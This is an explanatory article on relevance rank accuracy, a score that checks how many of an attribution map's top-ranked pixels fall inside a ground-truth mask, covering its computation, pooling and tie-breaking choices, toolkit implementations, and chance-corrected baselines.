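# Relevance rank accuracy: scoring attribution maps against ground-truth regions, and where the score stops making sense

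## Why compare an attribution map with a marked region?

Relevance rank accuracy is a score for explanations of a neural network's predictions. A researcher marks in advance the part of an input that ought to matter, runs an explanation method, and counts how many of the method's highest-ranked features fall inside the marked region. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) proposed the score for computer-generated pictures in which the exact pixels of every object were known.

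An attribution map is an explanation of a single prediction. It gives each input feature a number, called its relevance, that estimates how much the feature contributed to that prediction. For an image, the features are pixels, and the numbers form a heatmap that can be laid over the picture. Many papers use the term "saliency map", and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) treats the two terms as synonyms. The mask is the part of the input that the researcher marks.

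### One picture, eleven maps

Arras and colleagues trained a network that takes a picture of geometric solids on a grey floor, together with a question in English. For one picture the question was what material the large ball is made of, and the network answered, correctly, "metal". They then ran eleven explanation methods on that answer and measured what share of the total relevance landed on the ball. For a method named layer-wise relevance propagation the share was 0.98. For Integrated Gradients it was 0.80, for the plain gradient 0.25, for Grad-CAM 0.19 and for SmoothGrad 0.03. Only the method changed from one map to the next. (One picture doesn't rank the methods. Over the whole set of simple questions, SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient.)

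Attribution maps can disagree even when there is no bug. Suppose an image has two pixels, *a* and *b*, and a model's score is 3*a* + *b*. Pixel *a* is dark, at 0.1, and *b* is bright, at 0.9, so the score is 1.2. If relevance means how fast the score changes when a pixel changes, *a* gets 3 and *b* gets 1, so *a* ranks first. If relevance means how much of the current score comes from a pixel, *a* gets 0.3 and *b* gets 0.9, so *b* ranks first. Both rankings are correct because they use different meanings of "contributed".

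The common explanation methods in this literature differ in much the same way. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient method, which takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, as in the second ranking above. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. It then multiplies each average by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so that the relevances add up to the difference between the two images' scores. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

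Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and redistributes it backwards through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution to the layer above. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals at every rectifier, the unit that turns negative values into zero. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid for each visual pattern the network detects. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds them up, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the picture's size.

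SHAP needs no access to the network's internals, and Akhtar groups it with the methods that only query the model. It estimates each feature's Shapley value, which comes from game theory and is the average change in the prediction when the feature is added to different sets of other features.

### Nobody can look up the right map

Testing a classifier is easy in principle because its answers can be compared with the correct labels, but attribution maps have no correct labels to compare against. No weight in a trained network records how much one pixel contributed to the answer "metal". Even in the two-pixel model, where the reader knows the whole function, "contribution" has more than one defensible meaning.

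Judging maps by eye doesn't help much. Viewers are likely to approve of a heatmap that matches their expectations, but they usually want to find out whether the network behaves as they expect.

Researchers have responded in two broad ways. One is to alter the input and measure how the prediction changes. In an early version of this, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. To test a map this way, one alters the pixels with the highest relevance first; the more the prediction worsens, the better the map scores. The test doesn't rely on human opinion about what ought to matter. But, as Arras and colleagues object, the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on them may be unreliable.

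The alternative is to leave the input unchanged and compare the map with a mask. Scores that do this are called localisation scores, and relevance rank accuracy is one of them. The comparison takes little compute and uses the same model and data that the researcher wants to explain. But someone has to supply the mask and have a reason to trust it.

### How researchers used masks before 2020

The use of masks in this field came from object detection. Drawing boxes around objects in a million photographs costs much more than labelling each photograph "duck" or "barbell". In weakly supervised localisation, researchers try to get the boxes without drawing them. They train a classifier on the labels alone, compute a heatmap, and turn the heatmap into a box.

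Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. With five guesses per image, they got 46.4% of the test images wrong. The winner, whose system had learned from boxes, got 29.9% wrong. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, improved on the gradient maps' result with class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. They kept every pixel above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. Their error on the 2014 test set was 42.9%. A more elaborate rule for choosing boxes reduced it to 37.1%, with no change to the method that produced the maps.

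Predicted boxes are usually scored by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together. A value of at least 0.5 counts as a success. This is sensible for finding objects but less suitable for judging explanations, because a map has to cover the whole object to do well. Zhou and colleagues' map for "hen" concentrated on the bird's head, and their map for "barbell" on the plates. If the network recognises a hen by its head, a map of the head is a good explanation even though it gives a poor box. Simonyan and colleagues had expected their maps to catch only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used colour segmentation to extend the region over the rest of it.

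*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe et al., 2020) re-evaluated six methods from this line of work, giving each the same number of annotated images for tuning and using its best threshold. Class activation maps, the oldest of the six, produced an acceptable box for 63.5% of ImageNet images, averaged over three network designs. The five newer methods scored between 1.4 points lower and 0.3 points higher. A round blob in the middle of every image, which requires no network, scored 52.5%.

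The pointing game doesn't require a map to cover the whole object. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) took only the most relevant pixel of each map and counted a hit if it lay on an object of the right category or within 15 pixels of one. They too tested a baseline that always picks the centre of the image. Their hit rates, averaged over object categories, were as follows.

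| Hit rate in the pointing game | PASCAL VOC 2007 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| LRP, on the CNN-S network | 68.1% | 32.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' best method, on GoogleNet | 85.1% | 53.8% |

On the VOC photographs, LRP on one of the networks did slightly worse than always guessing the centre of the image. The centre is a much poorer guess on COCO, where images often hold several kinds of object. It is also poorer on a difficult subset of VOC that Zhang and colleagues picked out, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and shares it with another category. There the centre's hit rate dropped to 42.6%. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, also noticed how well the centre does on ImageNet. It does well because, as Arras and colleagues observe, the object in a classification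 photograph often sits in the middle and fills much of the frame. A hit rate near 70% may therefore be due more to how the photographs were composed than to the explanation method.

### The data, the model and the map

Masks have a deeper problem that a better baseline would not fix. The data contain features that predict the label, and the trained model uses some of them. A mask usually describes the data, or what a person considers important in the data, while the map is supposed to explain the model. A localisation score compares the mask directly with the map, so it does not measure whether the map shows the features the model used. A map's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model used, regardless of what a person expected it to use.

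An object's mask can differ from the parts of the image that best predict its label. Choe and colleagues give the example of duck photographs, which nearly always contain water but often don't show the duck's feet. A patch of water can therefore be stronger evidence for the label "duck" than a patch showing feet. Even if a scoring rule gives every patch exactly the right probability, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold recovers the duck's outline. Choe and colleagues prove more generally that knowing these probabilities exactly is not enough to recover the mask when some background cue is more closely tied to the label than some part of the object.

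A model may then learn to use the water as a shortcut, which is a feature outside the expected region that predicts the label. If a researcher draws a mask around the duck, four cases are possible.

| The network relies on | The map puts relevance on | Localisation score | The map is |
|---|---|---|---|
| the duck | the duck | high | right |
| the duck | the water | low | wrong |
| the water | the water | low | right |
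| the water | the duck | high | wrong |

The researcher can see the map and the score but not the left-hand column. A low score can come from a bad map of a sensible network or from a good map of a network that has learned a shortcut. A high score is ambiguous too, though people worry about that less.

Zhang and colleagues show a photograph in which relevance for a sink falls on the faucet. They list it as a failure and explain that faucets and sinks often occur together. But if the network has learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map is right and the pointing game has wrongly counted it as a miss.

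Arras and colleagues give a clearer example from their synthetic scenes. The network was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". There was a small brown cylinder elsewhere in the picture. All eleven maps scored 0.0. The obvious explanation, which they also give, is that the network had used the cylinder, so a map with no relevance on the ball was correct. They therefore argue that an evaluation should leave out questions that the network gets wrong.

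The case in the bottom row of the table, where a map scores high but is wrong about the model, is harder to identify. Gu and colleagues computed LRP maps for three well-known image classifiers, using each image's three most probable classes and then ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The maps for any one image were almost identical. Such a map can highlight the object whichever class it is meant to explain, and Gu and colleagues conclude that LRP fails to separate the classes. Arras and colleagues reply that similar maps are to be expected, because an ordinary image classifier processes the picture in largely the same way for every class until its final layer. The two groups disagree about whether the similarity comes from LRP or from the classifier, and comparing the maps with a mask cannot settle that question.

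*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game, which checks the map against what a human annotator found important, with a test that alters the image to check the map against what affects the classifier's output. When a map misses the annotator's box but passes the alteration test, the classifier has probably learned something effective and unexpected.

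Arras and colleagues controlled the data instead, placing every object on the same plain grey surface so that the background would contain no useful cues, such as water. This makes a mask around the objects a much better ground truth than a box drawn on a photograph. But the mask doesn't show which of the objects the network used to answer a given question, and a score computed from the mask depends on that too.

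## How is relevance rank accuracy computed?

Once a researcher has a mask, computing the score takes only sorting and counting. Let N be the number of features in the input and K the number inside the mask. The procedure that Arras and colleagues define comes to five steps:

1. Pool the channels. A colour image has three relevances per pixel, for red, green and blue; combine them into one.
2. Sort the pixels from most to least relevant.
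3. Keep the top K.
4. Count how many of those lie inside the mask.
5. Divide the count by K.

The score is |T ∩ M| / K, where T is the set of the top K features and M is the mask. It ranges from 0 to 1. It is undefined if the mask is empty and always 1 if the mask covers the whole input.

Here is a pooled map for a 4 by 4 pixel image. The mask is the four bold pixels in the middle, so K = 4.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
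|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 7 | **20** | **12** | 14 |
| Row 3 | 5 | **16** | **6** | 10 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The four highest relevances are 20, 16, 14 and 12. Three of them are in the mask, and the 14 lies just to its right, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. The mask's remaining pixel has a relevance of 6 and ranks tenth out of sixteen, but the score would be the same if it ranked fifth or last.

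### Ten ways to pool

Most explanation methods give a separate relevance to each colour channel, while a mask has one entry per pixel. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way of combining the channels, so they tried ten. All ten produce numbers that are zero or more. Six of them start from the raw relevances, and they can disagree about which pixel comes first:

| Pooling rule | Pixel A (5, −5, 0) | Pixel B (2, 2, 2) | Pixel C (−8, 0, 0) | Comes first |
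|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then drop the sign | 0 | 6 | 8 | C |
| Add, then set a negative total to zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | B |
| Largest absolute value | 5 | 2 | 8 | C |
| Sum of absolute values | 10 | 6 | 8 | A |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 7.1 | 3.5 | 8 | C |
| Sum of squares | 50 | 12 | 64 | C |

The other four rules set negative channel values to zero before pooling, so pixel C drops to zero and comes last. There are only four because the two "add" rules and the sum of absolute values are identical when no value is negative.

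The ten rules give at most eight different rankings. Taking a square root doesn't change the order of non-negative numbers, so the last two rows of the table always give the same ranking, and so do their clipped versions. But squaring changes relevance mass accuracy, the companion score that divides the relevance inside the mask by the total relevance. Suppose the one pixel in a mask has a relevance of 3 and three pixels outside have 1 each. The mask contains 3/6 of the relevance, or 0.5. After squaring, it contains 9/12, or 0.75, although the ranking is the same. This is probably why the squared rules gave the highest mass accuracies in Arras and colleagues' tests. For rank accuracy, the largest absolute value worked best for every method that needed pooling.

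"Best" here means highest-scoring. Arras and colleagues chose the pooling rule that gave each explanation method its highest score, using the same questions whose scores they then reported. That is a reasonable way to find out how well each method can do. Arras's script, *Code to evaluate XAI explanation methods*, scores every map under the six rules in the table and ranks the rules by mean score. But a researcher with new data who picks a rule from that ranking has had six attempts at a high score, and should either report all six results or choose the rule in advance.

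### Signs

With a single channel, as in a grey image or a spreadsheet column, only two rankings remain possible, depending on whether the researcher takes the absolute values of the relevances or sets the negative ones to zero.

For many methods, a negative relevance means that the feature counted against the answer. If the researcher takes absolute values, strong evidence against the answer ranks as high as strong evidence for it, and the score measures whether the map finds the features that mattered in either direction. If the researcher clips negative values to zero, evidence against the answer is treated the same as features that had no effect.

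One could also rank the signed values without clipping. This gives the same top K as clipping whenever at least K features have positive relevance. If fewer do, the signed ranking fills the remaining places with zeros before negative values, while clipping turns the negative values into zeros, so they all tie.

Rank accuracy uses only the order of the relevance values, so it can handle signed values. Mass accuracy can't, because it divides the relevance inside the mask by the total. If the relevance inside the mask is 5 and two features outside have 3 and −6, the total is 2 and the share inside the mask is 2.5, although a share can't exceed 1.

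### Ties

Clipping also produces ties, sometimes thousands of them. Arras and colleagues' formula orders relevances by a strict "greater than", so it doesn't define how to rank equal values. Arras's script flattens the map into a list, sorts it in ascending order, reverses it and takes the first K entries, with no rule for breaking ties.

If a sort keeps equal values in their original order, reversing the sorted list puts tied pixels from the bottom right of the picture first. A map with the same relevance everywhere would then score 1 for a mask along the bottom edge and 0 for a mask along the top. The script uses NumPy's default sort, which doesn't guarantee the order of equal values.

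A simple repair is to report the expected score under random tie-breaking. Suppose that *a* features rank strictly above the tied group at the cut-off, and that *h* of them are hits. The tied group contains *t* features, of which *u* are in the mask. The expected number of hits is

*h* + (K − *a*) × *u*/*t*.

Suppose the map for the same 4 by 4 image gives positive relevance to only two pixels, both in the mask. The other fourteen have zero relevance, and two of them are in the mask. If ties are broken at random, the expected number of hits is 2 + 2 × 2/14, or about 2.3, for an expected score of 0.57. The actual score can range from 0.5 to 1.0, depending on how the sort orders the tied pixels.

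Methods that assign one relevance to a whole patch of the image also create ties. Grad-CAM comes close to doing this. In Arras and colleagues' network, four convolutional layers reduce a 128 by 128 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers more than 300 pixels. The mask of a small object averages 189 pixels. Copying each cell's value to all its pixels would tie them. Arras and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells and so breaks most of the ties. But the order of the pixels within a cell then comes from the blending, since the network supplied no detail at that scale.

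Grad-CAM returned all zeros for some questions, and Arras and colleagues excluded those questions. The script would have stopped on them anyway, because it computes mass accuracy first, and zero divided by zero fails its check that the result lies between 0 and 1.

### Resizing the mask

The mask and the map must have the same dimensions. Arras and colleagues' scenes measure 320 by 480 pixels, but their network takes pictures of 128 by 128. They shrank each mask with the same operation they used on the picture. This leaves fractional values along an object's edge, where a new pixel covers both object and background. They counted every pixel with a non-zero value as inside the ground-truth region.

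This keeps the blurred border of the object in the mask, as they intended, but it also makes K larger. The average small-object mask of 189 pixels has roughly the area of a 14 by 14 square. Trimming one pixel from each side would leave 12 by 12, about a quarter less. The same trim would remove a much smaller share of a large object's mask. A researcher who counted a pixel only when the object filled at least half of it would get a smaller K, a different number of hits and possibly a different score from the same map.

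### What the Quantus toolkit does

Many researchers will compute the score with existing code. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) presented *Quantus*, a Python toolkit with more than 30 scores for explanations, including rank accuracy. They warn that results can be highly sensitive to parameter settings. When a user runs rank accuracy, the toolkit prints a warning that the choice of mask, the normalisation and the use of absolute values may affect the result. The mask and absolute values can affect this score, but normalising by a positive constant can't, because it preserves the order.

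Quantus lets users decide how to handle the signs of attributions, and it is easy to do this inconsistently. The introductory example on its project page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, takes absolute values for the gradient maps but keeps the signs for Integrated Gradients, then compares how stable the two methods are. Anyone who reused those maps for a localisation score would be comparing the methods under different sign rules.

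The same page warns that the original authors have not verified the implementations, and the warning was justified in at least one case. A Quantus demonstration notebook, with a log entry from December 2022, computes localisation scores for gradient maps of 20 photographs. It prints a rank accuracy of 0.00003986 for all 20, which is 2 divided by 50,176, the number of pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

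The printed value can't be right. For the second photograph, the notebook's Top-K intersection is 0.996, and the scores are all in thousandths, which suggests a cut-off of 1,000 pixels. So 996 of the 1,000 most relevant pixels were in the mask. Even if the mask had covered all 50,176 pixels of the photograph, rank accuracy would have been at least 996/50,176, or about 0.02, roughly 500 times the printed value. The most likely cause is a fault in the version of the code that produced the notebook. It is worth testing any implementation on a small case with a known answer, such as the 4 by 4 image above, before trusting it.

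### The same number under other names

Rank accuracy is closely related to measures used in information retrieval and image segmentation. Suppose *h* of the pixels selected from a map are in the mask. Precision is *h* divided by the number of pixels selected, and recall is *h* divided by the number of pixels in the mask. The Dice score, common in work on medical scans, is 2*h* divided by the sum of those two numbers.

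In general these three differ, because a map can pick too many pixels or too few. Rank accuracy always picks exactly K. Precision and recall are then both *h*/K, and Dice is 2*h*/2K, which is the same. So rank accuracy is precision, recall and Dice at once. (Information retrieval calls this quantity R-precision.)

Intersection over union follows from the same counts. The two sets share *h* pixels and together cover 2K − *h*. Writing *r* for rank accuracy, so that *h* = *r*K, gives

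intersection over union = *r*K / (2K − *r*K) = *r* / (2 − *r*).

A rank accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6. LRP's mean rank accuracy of 0.72 on Arras and colleagues' simple questions corresponds to an IoU of about 0.56. Converting each image's score before averaging would give a slightly higher figure, because the conversion curve bends upwards. The object-detection threshold of 0.5 IoU corresponds to a rank accuracy of 0.67.

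Rank accuracy turns the heatmap into a yes-or-no selection by keeping only the top K pixels. For any one image and mask, it puts maps in the same order as intersection over union would with the cut-off at K. This weakens one reason Arras and colleagues give for preferring their scores to intersection over union, which is that their scores don't require such a selection. Rank accuracy does remove the need to choose a threshold, since the mask supplies one.

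### How it differs from other localisation scores

The table below shows the differences using scores for the original 4 by 4 map and two altered versions. One version raises the relevance of a pixel just outside the mask from 14 to 1,000, and the other adds 100 to the relevance of every pixel.

| Score | Original map | One outside pixel raised to 1,000 | 100 added to every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
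| Rank accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss | hit |
| Top-K intersection, cut-off 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Top-K intersection, cut-off 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

One pixel lowers mass accuracy from 0.42 to 0.05. Rank accuracy does not change, because the pixel was already in the top four and fills only one place there, however large its value. In general, one stray pixel can change rank accuracy by at most 1/K. This limit matters because gradient maps often contain a few extreme values. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy generally varied more from question to question than rank accuracy, and they attribute this to such values.

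In the last column, 100 is added to every pixel's relevance, so the values run from 100 to 120 and the map is almost flat. Mass accuracy drops to 0.26, close to the quarter of the image that the mask covers, but rank accuracy is still 0.75. Rank accuracy gives the same score to a map that clearly separates the object from its surroundings and to one where the difference is barely above rounding error, as long as the pixels rank in the same order.

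Top-K intersection uses the same count as rank accuracy, but the user chooses the cut-off. If the cut-off is smaller than the mask, a map can score 1 without covering the whole mask. If it is larger, no map can score 1. For example, with a four-pixel mask and a cut-off of eight, the highest possible score is 0.5. A cut-off of K, the mask size, gives rank accuracy, and a cut-off of 1 gives the pointing game without its 15-pixel margin.

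The area under the ROC curve has no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the mask outranks a randomly chosen pixel outside it. In the 4 by 4 map there are 4 × 12 = 48 such pairs, and the inside pixel wins 41 of them. Since it uses the whole ranking, this score can be very forgiving at the top. Suppose that in a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, the 200 pixels of a mask take places 201 to 400. Each of them loses to only 200 of the 16,184 pixels outside, so the area under the curve is 0.99. Rank accuracy is 0. (Signs matter for this score too. The Quantus documentation gives keeping them as the default.)

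Two of the photographs in the Quantus notebook show how far the scores can diverge on real maps:

| | Photograph 15 | Photograph 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Top-K intersection | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.48 | 0.83 |

Photograph 15 has a much better map than photograph 20 by mass accuracy. By the area under the curve, however, photograph 20's map is good and photograph 15's is slightly worse than a random ranking. This is probably because the mask covers most of photograph 15 and little of photograph 20, and a large mask contains a lot of the relevance even when the map is poor. Rank accuracy depends on mask size in the same way.

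### Does the relevance have to cover the object?

Arras and colleagues say that both of their scores assume only that the "major" part of the relevance lies on the object, and that its spread needn't match the object's outline. This would be an advantage in cases like the hen recognised by its head. The claim is true of mass accuracy but only partly true of rank accuracy.

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, the mask covers 100 of them, and the network uses only half of the object. A faithful map puts all its relevance on those 50 pixels, so mass accuracy is 1. For rank accuracy, the first 50 places are all hits, but the other 50 must be filled from the 950 remaining pixels, which are tied at zero. Only 50 of those are in the mask, so random tie-breaking adds 50 × 50/950, or about 2.6 hits on average. The score is 52.6/100, or 0.53. If the network had used a quarter of the object, the score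 would have been 0.31.

A map gets a perfect rank accuracy only if every pixel in the mask outranks every pixel outside it, so the map must cover the whole mask. The relevance can still be uneven within the mask. A map can put 95% of its relevance on the hen's head and still score 1, as long as the faint relevance at each pixel of the body is higher than at any pixel in the background.

Something like this seems to happen in the benchmark. When Arras and colleagues used a mask of all the objects in a scene, Integrated Gradients had a mean mass accuracy of 0.97 but a mean rank accuracy of 0.72. Nearly all the relevance was on the objects, and yet more than a quarter of the top K pixels were in the background. (The comparison isn't exact, because the mass figure uses a squared pooling rule, which tends to concentrate relevance further.)

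So a perfectly faithful map can have a rank accuracy of 0.53. Reporting mass accuracy as well helps, because high mass accuracy with middling rank accuracy suggests that the relevance is on part of the object, while low values of both suggest that much of it is outside the object.

### Position plays no part

In the 4 by 4 map, the one miss is next to the mask. Swapping its value with the zero in the bottom left corner would make the map look worse, but the score would still be 0.75. The score depends only on how many of the top-ranked pixels are in the mask, not on where the others are.

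The penalty for a small displacement depends on the object's shape. Suppose the object is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and a map highlights the right shape but one pixel too far to the right. The map misses one column out of ten and scores 0.9. If the object is a line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide, and the map is shifted by one pixel perpendicular to the line, it scores 0. K is 100 in both cases, and most viewers would call both maps good.

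The input also doesn't have to be an image. Arras's script flattens the map and the mask into lists before sorting, and shuffling both lists in the same way would change nothing except how ties fall. The same calculation therefore works on any data with a number for each feature and a list of which features to count as correct, such as the columns of a spreadsheet or the time steps of a heart recording. According to the *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* (2024), Quantus accepts time series and tables, and has some support for text.

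## What score would a random map get, and when can two scores be compared?

A rank accuracy of 0.30 is high if the mask covers 2% of the picture, but worse than guessing if it covers 40%. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing what a random map would get.

### A random ranking

Suppose a map ranks its N features at random, with every order equally likely. Finding its top K is then like drawing K balls blindly from an urn of N balls, K of which are red. The number of red balls follows the hypergeometric distribution, and the probability of exactly *h* hits is

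C(K, *h*) × C(N − K, K − *h*) / C(N, K),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

In a random map, each of the top K places goes to a mask feature with probability K/N, so the expected number of hits is K × K/N. Dividing by K gives an expected score of K/N. This chance level equals the share of the input that the mask covers.

The variance of a hypergeometric count is K × (K/N) × (1 − K/N) × (N − K)/(N − 1). Dividing by K² turns it into the variance of the score, which simplifies to

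(1 − K/N)² / (N − 1).

A 128 by 128 image has N = 16,384 pixels. With a mask of 1,000 pixels, a random map's score has a mean of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.939/√16,383, or about 0.007. A map that scores 0.10 is more than five standard deviations above that mean, even though 90% of its top 1,000 pixels are outside the mask.

Luck affects the score more when there are few features, as in a spreadsheet with a dozen columns. The 4 by 4 map scored 0.75 against a chance level of 0.25. A random ranking would do at least as well in 49 of 1,820 draws, or 2.7% of the time. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025), which studies a related score for search results, makes the general point that a baseline needs a variance as well as a mean.

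### Smooth maps are luckier, and unluckier

The formula treats every pixel's rank as a separate draw. In a real attribution map, neighbouring pixels usually have similar relevance, so hits and misses come in clumps.

Suppose the top K pixels form a single blob about the size of the object. A randomly placed blob will usually miss a small object entirely and occasionally cover most of it. The average score can still be K/N, but individual scores will vary much more than the formula predicts.

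In an extreme case, a map gives one relevance to each 16 by 16 patch of a 224 by 224 picture. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tests one method that does this. The picture has 50,176 pixels, but the map has only 196 separate values. If the mask also consists of whole patches, the correct N for the variance is 196, and the standard deviation is 16 times the value calculated from the pixel count. Real masks cut through patches, which makes the factor smaller than 16.

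Averaging over many images reduces the effect of this kind of luck if the errors are independent. It doesn't help if the maps and masks share a bias, such as one toward the centre of the image.

### Fairer baselines

Comparing the method's map with randomly shifted copies of itself accounts for the clumping. To make each copy, we slide the map by a random distance in each direction, so that whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite one. We then score many copies and count how often one scores at least as high as the original. Over all N possible shifts, each mask pixel falls in the top K exactly K times, so the mean score is still K/N, but the spread now reflects the map's smoothness.

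Photographers tend to place objects near the centre of the picture, and a centred blob is a baseline that accounts for this. It selects the K pixels nearest the centre without using the picture's content or the network. Suppose a picture is 100 pixels square and the object is a 50-pixel square, 10 pixels to the right of the centre and 10 below it. A centred square of the same size overlaps the object in 40 × 40 pixels and scores 1,600/2,500, or 0.64, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

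The same effect appears in DNA. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint by Han and Kim (2026), studies models that predict where certain proteins bind. Each protein recognises a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. Han and Kim take the motif-length stretch with the most relevance and score it by how much of the motif it covers. This is close to rank accuracy, except that the selected features must be adjacent. Researchers often cut the DNA windows so that the motif lies near the middle. Han and Kim calculated that placing the stretch using only knowledge of where motifs tend to lie gives an expected score 1.6 to 2.0 times that of placing it uniformly at random.

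Comparing a map's score with an edge detector's tests whether the map needed the network. An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply, which often include an object's outline. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested sixteen explanation methods on images of T- and L-shaped block figures with noisy backgrounds, and compared them with two edge filters, random noise and the picture itself used as a map. Popular methods often failed to beat the random baselines and edge filters by a statistically significant margin. One of the scores, called precision in the paper, is rank accuracy computed on absolute values, but the main analysis uses two other scores. If a map only ties with an edge filter, its score gives no evidence that the map depends on the network. The map may still be right, since a network may rely on edges.

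None of the eleven methods in Arras and colleagues' tables is a baseline of this kind, but their data allow a rough estimate of one. On their simple questions, the target object covers 428 pixels on average, which gives a chance level of 0.026. All the objects in a scene together cover 2,654 pixels. If a map ranked every object pixel above the background, regardless of the question, about 428/2,654 of its top pixels would fall on the target, for a score of 0.16. Deconvnet, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, averaged 0.21, which is eight times the chance level but only slightly better than this hypothetical map.

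### The skill score

The skill score measures how far a score is above chance, as a share of the possible gain:

skill = (score − K/N) / (1 − K/N).

It is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. The example below uses the average mask sizes in two of Cedro and Chlebus's datasets, one of chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and one of pet photographs. The raw scores are invented.

| | Mask covers 1.4% | Mask covers 29.7% |
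|---|---|---|
| Raw score (invented) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Chance level | 0.014 | 0.297 |
| Score divided by chance | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Skill score | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The pet maps look much better by raw score, but the X-ray maps look better when the scores are divided by chance. This is because a smaller mask allows a larger ratio. A map can score at most 3.4 times chance on the pets, but 71 times chance on the X-rays. The two results are almost the same by skill score.

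One reason to prefer skill to the ratio is that the standard deviation of a random ranking's skill doesn't depend on the mask. Dividing the standard deviation of a random score by (1 − K/N) leaves 1/√(N − 1). So for pictures with the same number of pixels, equal skill scores are the same number of standard deviations above the average random score, whatever the sizes of the masks. This exact result applies only to rankings that are random pixel by pixel.

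The formula also works with other baselines in place of K/N. A map that scores 0.60 on the off-centre square above has a skill of 0.47 against a random ranking but −0.11 against the centred square. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) uses skill scores measured against random explanations on temperature maps.

Han and Kim applied the same correction to five proteins from an earlier test, in which CTCF and MAX had counted as successes, GATA1 as a partial failure, and TBP and SP1 as almost complete failures. They trained their own models and used the chance level that allows for the motif's position.

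| Protein | Raw score | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

GATA1 beats MAX both before and after correcting for chance, so this ranking doesn't support Han and Kim's argument that the correction breaks up the old grouping. Chance levels this small hardly change a score of 0.3 or 0.5, so GATA1's new position must come mainly from something else. The correction matters more for TBP and SP1, whose scores of about 0.01 might look like very weak successes without knowing that chance alone would give about 0.05.

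Han and Kim treat the two negative values as indistinguishable from chance, but the maps may be worse than chance. When the mask is small, a skill score cannot fall far below zero, because a map that misses completely gets −K/(N − K). With TBP's chance level, the lowest possible score is −0.056, so −0.042 is three quarters of the way from chance to the minimum. For SP1, Han and Kim report the highest relevance at position 5 in a window of 512 letters, while the motif is at 244. The maps may well assign more relevance to the edge of the window, which would explain why they score below chance.

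### Masks that cover most of the picture

A large mask guarantees a high score. Only N − K features lie outside it, so at most N − K of the top K places can be misses. If K is more than half of N, at least K − (N − K) = 2K − N places must be hits. Dividing by K gives the lowest possible score:

2 − N/K.

| Share of the input in the mask | Lowest possible score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
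| 60% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.90 |

When the mask covers 80% of the picture, a map that ranks every background pixel first still scores 0.75. Its skill score is −0.25, which shows that it does worse than a random map. But the skill score also magnifies small differences. It maps raw scores between 0.80 and 1 onto the range from 0 to 1, so a raw difference of 0.02 becomes a difference of 0.10 in skill.

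Satellite pictures often have masks like this, because a single field or forest can fill most of the frame. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested rank accuracy and Top-K intersection on such pictures in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* and concluded that localisation scores are unreliable for classes that cover a large area.

### Enlarging the mask

Researchers sometimes have to decide whether a mask should include an object's shadow, its border or the other objects in the scene. Enlarging the mask can never lower mass accuracy, the share of total relevance that falls inside the mask. The added features have relevances of zero or more after pooling, so they can't reduce the relevance inside, and the total stays the same.

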